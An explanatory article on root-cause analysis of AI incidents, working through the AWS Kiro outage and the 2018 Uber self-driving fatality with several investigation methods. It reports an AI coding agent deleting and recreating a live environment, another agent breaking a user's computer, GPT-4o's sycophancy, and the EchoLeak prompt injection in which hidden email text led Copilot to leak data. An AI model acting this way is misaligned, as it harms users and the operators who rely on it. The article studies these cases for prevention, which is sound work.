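# Root-cause analysis of AI incidents: human workarounds, optimisation targets and organisational incentives

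## What a root-cause analysis of an AI incident is

Root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry into why something went wrong, meant to stop it from happening again. Factories, airlines and hospitals have relied on it for decades. Investigators now also apply it to events in which an AI system, such as a medical model, a chatbot or a self-driving car, causes harm or nearly does. After finding the part that broke, they can also ask how people had adapted to the system, what the system was optimising, and what the organisation around it rewarded or neglected.

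A small outage shows what those extra questions add. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's own AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to Cost Explorer, the service customers use to see what they are spending. The service then went down in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. On this account, the cause was that somebody had permissions they shouldn't have had, and the company has fixed the problem by making a second person review access to live systems.

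The Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) helps answer the three questions about the same outage. How had people adapted to the tool? Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had skipped the approval from a second person that such changes normally need. What was Kiro optimising? It had an issue to resolve, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which took 13 hours to fix. What did Amazon reward? According to employees, it wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely.

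None of this refutes Amazon's version. The permissions were too broad, and Amazon denies the newspaper's further claim that a second AI-related event hit AWS. But an investigator can find more to check and fix in the longer account. Peer review may well catch the next bad deletion, but it won't stop an agent from treating deletion as an ordinary repair.

### Incidents, near misses and causes

The usual starting point for defining an AI incident is a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, use the term for an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. They list four sorts of harm:

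- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counting as harm to property.

Because the definition includes the words "use" and "indirectly", an event can count as an AI incident even if the system didn't malfunction and a person misused it. Amazon's statement to the Financial Times that the outage was "user error, not AI error" therefore didn't settle whether it was an AI incident. A better objection would be that the outage did little harm, since Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, but the definition sets no minimum level of harm.

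Early labels can also be wrong. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a "malfunction" and "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the changes. An investigator who started from the monitor's entry would look for a tool that broke its rules, when it would be more useful to ask why the rules permitted the changes.

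A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", separate from incidents, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts them as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list this as an unsettled question in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Older safety fields do collect them. NASA (2017), in a since-replaced edition of its investigation rules, covered "close calls" alongside accidents. Close calls are worth investigating because they can have the same causes as a disaster and can reveal those causes without anyone being hurt.

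The proximate cause is the last act or failure before the harm, which in the AWS case was the deletion. A contributing factor is a condition that made the event possible or more likely, whether or not it was sufficient alone. The missing second approval is one, and the adoption target might be another. A root cause is further back in the causal chain, and changing it would prevent this event and others like it. The slides *Learning From NASA Mishaps* describe the common habit of finding the part or person that failed, naming the immediate cause and stopping there. The underlying causes then remain and can produce another mishap.

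How far back to trace the causes of an incident is partly a choice. Some accidents have no single root cause, which is why the term has many critics. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of industrial disasters to AI and stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

"Contributing factor" has competing definitions too. NASA's rules reserved it for conditions whose removal alone would *not* have prevented the event. Annex 13, the international rules for air accident investigation, includes anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The aviation definition suits AI better because a language model can respond to the same instruction with a harmless fix one day and a deletion the next, so an investigator can often show only that a condition made the incident more likely. *Removal of “Causes”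 in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, goes further. It argues for dropping the word "causes" altogether, because journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading, and they read it as blame.

### The but-for test

To decide whether something was a cause, investigators usually ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. ICAO (2008), the UN agency for civil aviation, quotes a similar definition from its own manual, in which a cause is something that "if eliminated or avoided would have prevented the occurrence" or reduced the damage. Kiro's permissions clearly meet this test, because the tool could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role. The missing approval also meets it if the second person would have read the request and said no.

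That proviso is hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a court case in which a crewman fell overboard from a tug that had no life preserver and drowned. Even if the tug had carried one, it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to throw it, in time and far enough to save him.

The test also doesn't specify what should replace the thing removed. If a careful engineer with the same permissions had done the work instead of Kiro, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up, but it might still have gone down if the engineer had been hurried and inclined to use deletion scripts. Amazon's remark that the same issue could occur with any tool is about outages of this general kind, so it can be true even if this particular outage would never have happened without the agent.

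The test also counts far too many things as causes. In an example from the encyclopedia, oxygen in the air over England was necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody calls it a cause. Investigators can deal with this by considering only conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed.

Overdetermination, where two causes were each enough on their own, is harder to handle. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire wouldn't have saved the house, so the but-for test gives the absurd result that neither fire was a cause.

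AI incidents can easily follow this pattern. Suppose a hospital buys a model to warn nurses about patients who are getting worse. One night the model gives a very sick patient a low score and sends no alert. The nurses, tired of false alarms, have also muted their pagers. If the model had sent an alert, nobody would have heard it. Unmuting the pagers would not have helped either, because there was no alert to hear. Each failure therefore looks irrelevant under the but-for test, and the hospital fixes neither.

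The best-known repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition *c* is a cause of a harm *e* if, among the conditions that actually held, there is some set *S* such that

- *S* was sufficient for *e*, and
- *S* without *c* was not.

Suppose *e* is "no warning reached the nurses". The set {patient in decline, model silent} is sufficient for *e*, but {patient in decline} alone is not, so the model's silence was a cause. By the same argument, using the set {patient in decline, pagers muted}, the muting was also a cause. In practice, analysts therefore need to consider removing suspected causes in pairs as well as one at a time. Unless the hospital fixes both problems, the nurses will get no warning about the next patient either, so for prevention it hardly matters if, as a philosopher might object, the muting had no effect that night because there was no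 alert to mute.

Researchers have also applied the but-for question to many AI incidents at once. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out the 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 cases from the AI Incident Database. Of those workplace incidents, 214 involved job tasks that workers had rated in a survey. For each task, the team asked whether news reports showed the AI with a trait that workers did not want (such as being too imaginative when they preferred practical), and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had had the trait they preferred. They concluded that mismatched traits caused 83% of the workplace incidents.

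That number is less reliable than it looks, because news stories seldom contain the information a counterfactual needs, and testing twelve pairs of traits gave up to twelve chances of finding a mismatch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also traced 74% of the mismatches to developers' design choices, but they did so by surveying 197 developers about what such systems should be like. The survey is evidence of developers' general preferences, and much weaker evidence of why the people who built a particular failed system made the choices they did.

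### How the practice reached AI

Root-cause analysis began in manufacturing. At Toyota, Taiichi Ohno described a routine of asking "why?" five times, each time about the previous answer. In the 1960s, Kaoru Ishikawa popularised the fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of a defect into branches. Aviation made the inquiry formal and separated it from blame. Under Annex 13, naming a cause does not imply fault or liability. Hospitals adopted the method in the 1990s. It reached AI later, and the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news reports, opened in 2020. AI companies also began to publish their own post-mortems, including OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that caused its chatbot to flatter people.

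By 2026, the arguments were about agents and who gets to record the cause of an incident. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a further string of outages at Amazon. An internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC that reference disappeared before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error which Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far. Sidhu and colleagues' description of incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" seems fair.

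A predictive model learns from past cases to match a label, the value its developers have chosen as the right answer. If the label is a poor stand-in for what people care about, the model can match it very well and still do harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a widely cited American model that helped decide which patients got extra care. Its developers used health-care costs as a proxy for how sick each patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

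A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on ratings of its answers, or on rewards for finishing tasks, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was meant partly to make better use of user feedback but made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

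An AI agent is usually a language model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, so its errors affect real things. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until it no longer worked.

### The three questions

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into problems with the system, problems with its context, and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The scheme is useful, but it has no separate category for users' habits or the organisation's incentives, which the three questions cover.

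Investigators ask where people departed from the prescribed way of working and what obstacle they were trying to get past. Such a departure is a workaround, and it is often sensible. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to generally assume that people acted in good faith on the information they had.

Investigators try to identify the system's optimisation target, which is the quantity it was trained, tuned or instructed to maximise or minimise. They then compare that quantity with the outcome people cared about.

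An organisation contributes to an incident through what it measures, pays for, praises or punishes, and through what it leaves undone. The standard cautionary example is Boeing's 737 MAX-8. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

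The answers may form a chain, in which an incentive shapes the target, the target creates friction, and people work around the friction. In the hospital with the muted pagers, managers might ask for a model that catches as many cases as possible because they have to answer for every missed one. The model would then raise so many false alarms that the nurses mute their pagers.

This is a hypothesis, and investigators have to test every link of it in every case. The AWS outage fits it closely, since there was an adoption target, a tool that by default asks for authorisation before each action, and an engineer who let it run. But neither Amazon nor the Financial Times offers evidence that the engineer was thinking about the target or found the prompts a nuisance. Amazon says the permissions were broader "than expected", so the engineer may not have known about them. Records could show whether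 the role was already too broad before Kiro's launch in July 2025. If it was, the push for AI did not create the excess permissions, though it may have led to more use of them.

In other cases, part of the chain is missing or the order is reversed. The health-cost model caused harm without any human workaround, and Kroll and colleagues blame poor risk perception rather than incentives, since the developers had worried about bias but missed it in their own proxy. With GPT-4o, the users' behaviour may have come first. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI had just given user feedback more influence over the model.

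## Reconstructing the event and mapping its causes

Investigators have to establish what happened, and in what order, before they can ask why. Few AI incidents have as full a public record as the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

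The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash down to hundredths of a second.

### The last six seconds

The investigators used several records that they could check against one another. Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data, a camera inside the car showed where Vasquez was looking, and the tablet on the dashboard logged every touch. Police obtained records from the streaming services on her phone. Put together, they give this sequence (lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance):

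| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classes her as "other", standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
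| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; system suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
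| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't predict where the object was heading, so it assumed by default that an "other" was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a succession of new objects, each either stationary or moving parallel to the car. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing.

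Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or applying the brakes very abruptly, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a crash after the delay, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

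The board's figures give a rough estimate of how much the one-second suppression mattered. With 1.2 seconds to go, the car was doing 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Full permitted braking (7 m/s²) from that instant would have given an impact speed of √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s (18 mph). But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph, so removing the suppression alone would have achieved rather little. After the crash Uber removed it and also raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same arithmetic reduces the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

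Recognising Herzberg earlier would have helped far more. When Uber reran the scene in simulation with software from September 2018, the system identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left, which prevented the crash.

The records also conflicted with Vasquez's account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet logged no interaction. Her phone account had streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., covering the entire trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the spot where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the claim that she was watching it is an inference,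 though a strong one.

Video can also mislead. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the dashcam footage suggests. In the footage, Herzberg emerges from near-darkness about two seconds before impact, and a viewer could easily conclude that no human would have seen her. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the car slowly could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

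The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tempe police also thought the crash was avoidable. Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, disputes the police analysis, partly because it applied data about ordinary drivers to a person supervising a self-driving car. If supervisors react more slowly even when they are watching, they have less time to avoid a crash, and it is less certain that Herzberg would have survived if the phone had not distracted the operator.

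### The months before

A second-by-second timeline can't show decisions made months earlier, so the investigators also compiled a longer history. In September and October 2017 Uber went from two people in each test car to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting anything unusual. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

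The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's installation switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's movements slightly. The simulated car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

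Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a stake in the result. The crash speed was also right at the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, with similar results. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its policy called for dismissal, but it retrained half of them instead. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed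 Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of the road. Operators also rehearsed such encounters with dummies in the company's training course. Uber was therefore training its operators for an event that its software was badly equipped to predict.

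### Five whys and the fault tree

The next step is to organise these facts into causes, and the choice of method affects which ones an investigator notices. Toyota's five whys is the quickest:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? Nobody braked in time.
2. Why did nobody brake? The operator was looking down.
3. Why was she looking down? She was streaming a television show.
4. Why could she do that for a whole trip? Supervisors rarely checked the footage.
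5. Why did they rarely check? Uber had no safety department to make them.

This is a useful result for five minutes' work, since it gets past the operator to the company. But the second answer could just as well have been that the software suppressed braking. The following answers would then have been about false alarms and immature sensors, and the analyst might never have reached the supervisors. Each question allows only one answer, so the first few answers determine which part of the accident the analyst sees. There is also no good reason to stop at five questions. A sixth might lead to the state of Arizona, which let Uber test without reviewing its plans.

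A fault tree can hold several causes at once. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works downwards, joining causes with AND where all of them had to occur and with OR where any one was enough. A simple tree for a test car hitting a pedestrian might use these events:

- *H*: a pedestrian crosses the car's path
- *L*: Uber's software recognises the danger too late
- *S*: the software recognises the danger but withholds the hard braking needed
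- *A*: the operator is looking away
- *N*: nobody else in the car warns the operator
- *V*: Volvo's emergency braking is off

The collision then requires

*H* AND (*L* OR *S*) AND *A* AND *N* AND *V*.

Multiplying this out gives two minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that are just enough to produce the accident: {*H*, *L*, *A*, *N*, *V*} and {*H*, *S*, *A*, *N*, *V*}. The logic is that of the NESS test. Better recognition software would prevent only the first combination, whereas an attentive operator, a colleague to shout a warning or a working Volvo brake would prevent both, because each removes an event that appears in both sets.

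The tree treats every safeguard as either working or failed, which is too neat. A second person might have shouted too late, and in three of Volvo's twenty simulations its brakes only reduced the impact. The tree also makes it tempting to treat the failures as independent. The chance of an operator looking away with nobody there to warn her is

P(*A* and *N*) = P(*N*) × P(*A* given *N*).

An operator is probably more likely to watch television when she is alone. If so, multiplying the overall rates of *A* and *N* would understate the danger. The NTSB makes a similar point when it describes the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities.

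Uber's missing safety plan has no obvious place in this tree, because it made several of the failures more likely without guaranteeing any of them. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, criticise chain-of-events models on these grounds, using smoking as an example. Some people with lung cancer have never smoked, so strictly linear reasoning would imply that smoking is not a cause of lung cancer.

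### HFACS: sorting failures into fixed categories

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) comes from aviation, and it gives the analyst a ready-made set of categories on four levels. The Tempe facts fit into them roughly as follows:

- **Unsafe acts.** Vasquez's phone use counts as a violation, because she broke a known rule, and not as an honest error. HFACS then distinguishes routine violations from exceptional ones, and the 18 earlier cases at Uber suggest that this one may have been fairly routine.
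- **Preconditions for unsafe acts.** These include automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.
- **Unsafe supervision.** The unwatched footage belongs here, and so does Uber's decision to plan shifts with a single operator.
- **Organisational influences.** The main ones are the missing safety plan and the lack of staff with a background in safety.

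The fixed categories in HFACS let an investigator compare many accidents and count which failures recur. They also prompt questions about supervision that a hurried analyst might skip. But HFACS was built around a human who does something unsafe, and in Tempe the software was driving. An investigator would have to file the software's repeated reclassification of Herzberg under "technical environment", as background to Vasquez's behaviour, which would seriously distort the account of an AI incident. The original four levels also stop at the edge of the company, so they leave out Arizona's failure to review Uber's testing, although newer versions of HFACS have added a level for government.

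### AcciMap: placing causes on levels

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed AcciMap in 1997 to show how decisions in government and management combine with events on the ground. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Uber crash and recommended this one for investigating road collisions. Their procedure works like this:

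1. List everyone who shared responsibility for safety, and place each of them on a level. The result is called an actor map. Rasmussen used six levels. Stanton and colleagues used eight, from international influences at the top, through governments, regulators, company management and operational management, down to the driving itself and the equipment and surroundings. They found 19 actors.
2. For each actor, ask what they did or failed to do that influenced the collision. This produced 39 decisions, actions and events.
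3. Put each of these on its actor's level and draw arrows to whatever it influenced.
4. Work through the finished map and look for a remedy at every level. The team came up with 21 recommendations, from international standards for testing automated vehicles down to putting phones in the glovebox before setting off.

One path through the map starts in California, where regulators wanted Uber to obtain a testing permit. Uber argued that it didn't need one with a driver in the car, and the state revoked its registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, probably hoping for economic growth. Arizona required no application, so no official had to approve the plan to put one person in each car.

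The map also includes the city's planners. Four signs told pedestrians not to cross at the crash site, but decorative brickwork on the central reservation looked like a footpath. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. A fault tree of the car would probably not have included any of this.

An arrow on an AcciMap, however, is only a claim that one factor influenced another. The method doesn't require anybody to test whether the accident would have happened without the first factor. The map is also only as accurate as its timeline. Stanton and colleagues worked before the NTSB had published its final report, and they wrote that the road had no lighting, but it had street lights, and five of the six near the site were working when police arrived. An investigator who relied on the map would have spent effort on the wrong problem.

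Their verdict in favour of AcciMap also deserves somewhat less weight because they scored the methods themselves, and two of their four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen's own theory of accidents. They acknowledge that it is no surprise AcciMap scored well against his principles. They also warn that without fixed categories the map depends on the analyst's judgement, so it is unclear whether two analysts would draw the same one.

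### CAST: asking why each action seemed sensible

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from a different idea of what an accident is. In her theory, safety depends on people and machines controlling one another through instructions and feedback, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Her method for investigating them is called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, or CAST. Her 2019 handbook sets it out in five steps:

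1. **Assemble the basic facts.** Define the system under study, the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the safety constraints that should have prevented the hazard. Describe the events without assigning blame, and write down the questions that each event raises. Examine how the physical equipment and its safeguards performed.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Show who or what controlled each part of the system, with arrows down for instructions and arrows up for feedback.
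3. **Examine each controller.** Ask what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, what it knew or wrongly believed, and why its action made sense in the circumstances.
4. **Look at the structure as a whole.** Search for problems that no single controller explains, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture, commercial pressure or gradual change over time.
5. **Recommend changes**, assign responsibility for them, and arrange to find out whether they work.

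For the Tempe crash, step 3 might start like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | What they knew | Why it could seem sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watch the road and take over | The car had managed this route many times; she got no signal when it suppressed braking | Intervention was seldom necessary, and nobody had ever reprimanded her |
| Uber's engineers | Decide when the car brakes | The software raised false alarms | Braking hard for phantom obstacles is dangerous, and a human was there for real ones |
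| Uber's managers | Staff the cars and supervise operators | The tablet had made note-taking easier; they had footage but rarely looked at it | One person could apparently do both jobs, so the company could run more cars |
| Arizona officials | Protect the public during testing | Very little, since they asked for no application | Light rules attracted companies, and a person sat in every car |
| Federal road safety officials | Set vehicle standards | Only what developers volunteered | They wanted to avoid stifling a new technology |

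The last column is partly conjecture. The NTSB recorded the engineers' concern about false alarms and the managers' wish to run more cars, but a gaze recording can't show what Vasquez was thinking. A proper CAST analysis would need long interviews with all these people, and those who fear prosecution have good reason not to talk.

Even this rough version shows a mutual dependency that the other methods tend to miss. The engineers allowed the software to withhold braking because an operator would step in, and the operator could relax because the software nearly always worked without help. Yet no signal passed between them until 0.2 seconds before impact. A fault tree would list "software withholds braking" and "operator looks away" as two separate failures, whereas a control structure shows them as a single gap in feedback. This suggests alerting the operator as soon as the software detects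 an emergency. In Tempe, that would have given Vasquez an extra second, which might not have been enough to save Herzberg, but it might help a great deal in a slower emergency.

CAST takes a lot of time and expertise, as Stanton and colleagues point out. Its other drawbacks are that it assumes control runs down a hierarchy and doesn't rank the causes it finds. A small team with one afternoon would probably do better with a careful timeline and a fault tree. But the extra work of CAST seems worth it when a system has killed somebody and the operator and the software each depended on the other.

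### Who got the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

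The board's findings include the suppressed braking and the lost tracking history, but this summary doesn't mention them, except to the extent that "risk assessment" covers them. People who read only the summary could easily conclude that the car was reliable and the driver was at fault.

The board does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In the separate criminal case, an Arizona county attorney concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges over the death, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

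The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish is particularly concerned with people who had only limited control over what the system did. Vasquez didn't choose to work alone, disable the Volvo's brakes or write software that would wait silently for her to act. Her employer had also given her the task of monitoring automation for failures, and the NTSB's review of the research concludes that humans are very poor at this.

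There is still a good case for holding the operator responsible. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and had told her not to use a phone. She streamed a show for the whole trip and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, which goes well beyond the lapses in attention anyone might have during a dull shift. The board describes her 26.5-second look as a clear example of deliberate distraction. The danger to other people was obvious, and watching the road was her main job. If complacency excused all this, it is hard to see what an operator could be responsible for. Punishment may also deter other operators, at least if they think somebody might check.

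Elish's idea therefore fits the prosecutions better than the investigation. Vasquez had real control over the outcome and misused it. The NTSB cited Uber's failures alongside hers, while the courts dealt only with her. Her guilt is of little help in preventing another crash. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable", and another operator alone in a car might well have become inattentive in the same way. Uber seems to have accepted this. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

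### Adapting the method to AI agents

Uber's driving system recorded what it had detected, how it had classified it and what it planned to do, so investigators could follow the error through the software step by step. An AI agent built on a language model is harder to take apart. It may read a web page, misunderstand an instruction and run a command, and the reason could lie in its training, in the page or in the way somebody phrased the task. Ezell and colleagues adapted accident analysis to such systems, and for each of their three groups of causes they say which records an investigator would need:

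| Group | What it covers | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding (the code connecting the model to its tools) | The system prompt, system documentation, change logs, logs from the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | How the user set the task; the tools available; the information the agent came across | User prompts, web pages and emails it read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
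| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | Chain of thought, responses and actions, with timestamps |

The cognitive error happens last, and the other two groups help to explain it. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of error with an agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation), or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the error handling when writing the code (action). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for visible mistakes and don't assume that agents think like people.

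Investigators can use these categories to form hypotheses, then test them against the records. For example, researchers found a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor is the malicious email, and the system factor is scaffolding that caught neither the instructions going in nor the data coming out.

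The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as suspicious and complied anyway. These errors would need different fixes, and public information isn't enough to tell which one occurred. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's chain of thought and the change logs for Microsoft's fix, which they could get only if the company kept those records and handed them over. Even a complete chain of thought might not show which error occurred, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

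Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a model, but their scheme has no equivalent of the two HFACS levels for supervision and organisational influences. Their causal chain begins with how developers trained and designed the system, and does not cover why they did it that way or who was supposed to check.

The Tempe crash shows how much this leaves out. The framework could describe Uber's software quite well, with the changing classifications as errors of understanding and the suppressed braking as a system factor. But its list of records to keep omits staffing decisions, supervision records and safety policies. The change logs come closest, but they cover only the training and the software. An investigator who collected every record on the list would know what the car did in the 5.6 seconds before impact, but not why Vasquez was alone in it or why nobody had checked her footage.

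## Finding out how people adapted to the system

Procedures describe how their writers expect the work to go, which safety researchers call work-as-imagined. Staff have to cope with problems such as flat batteries, absent colleagues and sleeping patients, and what they actually do is called work-as-done. An investigator who knows only the written procedure may think staff departed from it only on the day of the incident, although they may have been doing so for years.

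In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) followed nurses at two Australian hospitals that used an electronic system for giving medicines. Nurses were required to take a computer on a trolley to the bedside and check the patient's record there. But if the patient had an antibiotic-resistant infection, nurses often left the trolley at the door, because wheeling it in and out could spread the infection. Instead, they memorised the prescription, copied it onto paper or had a colleague read it out from the doorway. One nurse said she was weighing the risk of spreading bacteria against the risk of a medication error.

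Investigators therefore start, as in CAST, by assuming that what people did made sense to them at the time, an assumption known as the local rationality principle. Behaviour that made sense to someone may still have been wrong, and the Uber operator's phone use may have made sense to her too. Asking why the nurse broke the rule is likely to produce an answer about her. Investigators can instead ask what would have happened if she had followed it, and so find the infection risk, which the hospital can do something about.

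### How a workaround comes about

Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on about 300 articles to describe how workarounds arise. One of his examples comes from insurance call centres, and it fits his sequence roughly like this:

1. There is an obstacle. The software won't give a price until the operator has filled in certain fields about the customer.
2. The obstacle blocks a goal. The operator wants to give the caller a quote.
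3. The operator thinks of options, such as questioning the caller at length, giving up on the sale or typing in dummy data. Which options come to mind depends on how well the operator knows the system.
4. The operator chooses, weighing the effort and the benefit against the risk of getting caught. Ethics may matter here, and so may what the company monitors and rewards.
5. Consequences follow, some of them elsewhere. The caller gets a price, and the company's customer records fill up with invented details.

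If the company later trained a model on those records, the model would learn from the made-up data, and anyone investigating its mistakes would have to trace them back to a quotation form. The sequence also helps investigators choose a remedy. Threatening to discipline operators affects only the fourth step, by making dummy data riskier to enter. Letting operators give a rough quote without the missing fields removes the obstacle that led them to invent data.

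Alter's definition covers only changes people make to achieve a goal. Forgetting a step or stopping paying attention is a mistake, not a workaround, and usually needs a different fix.

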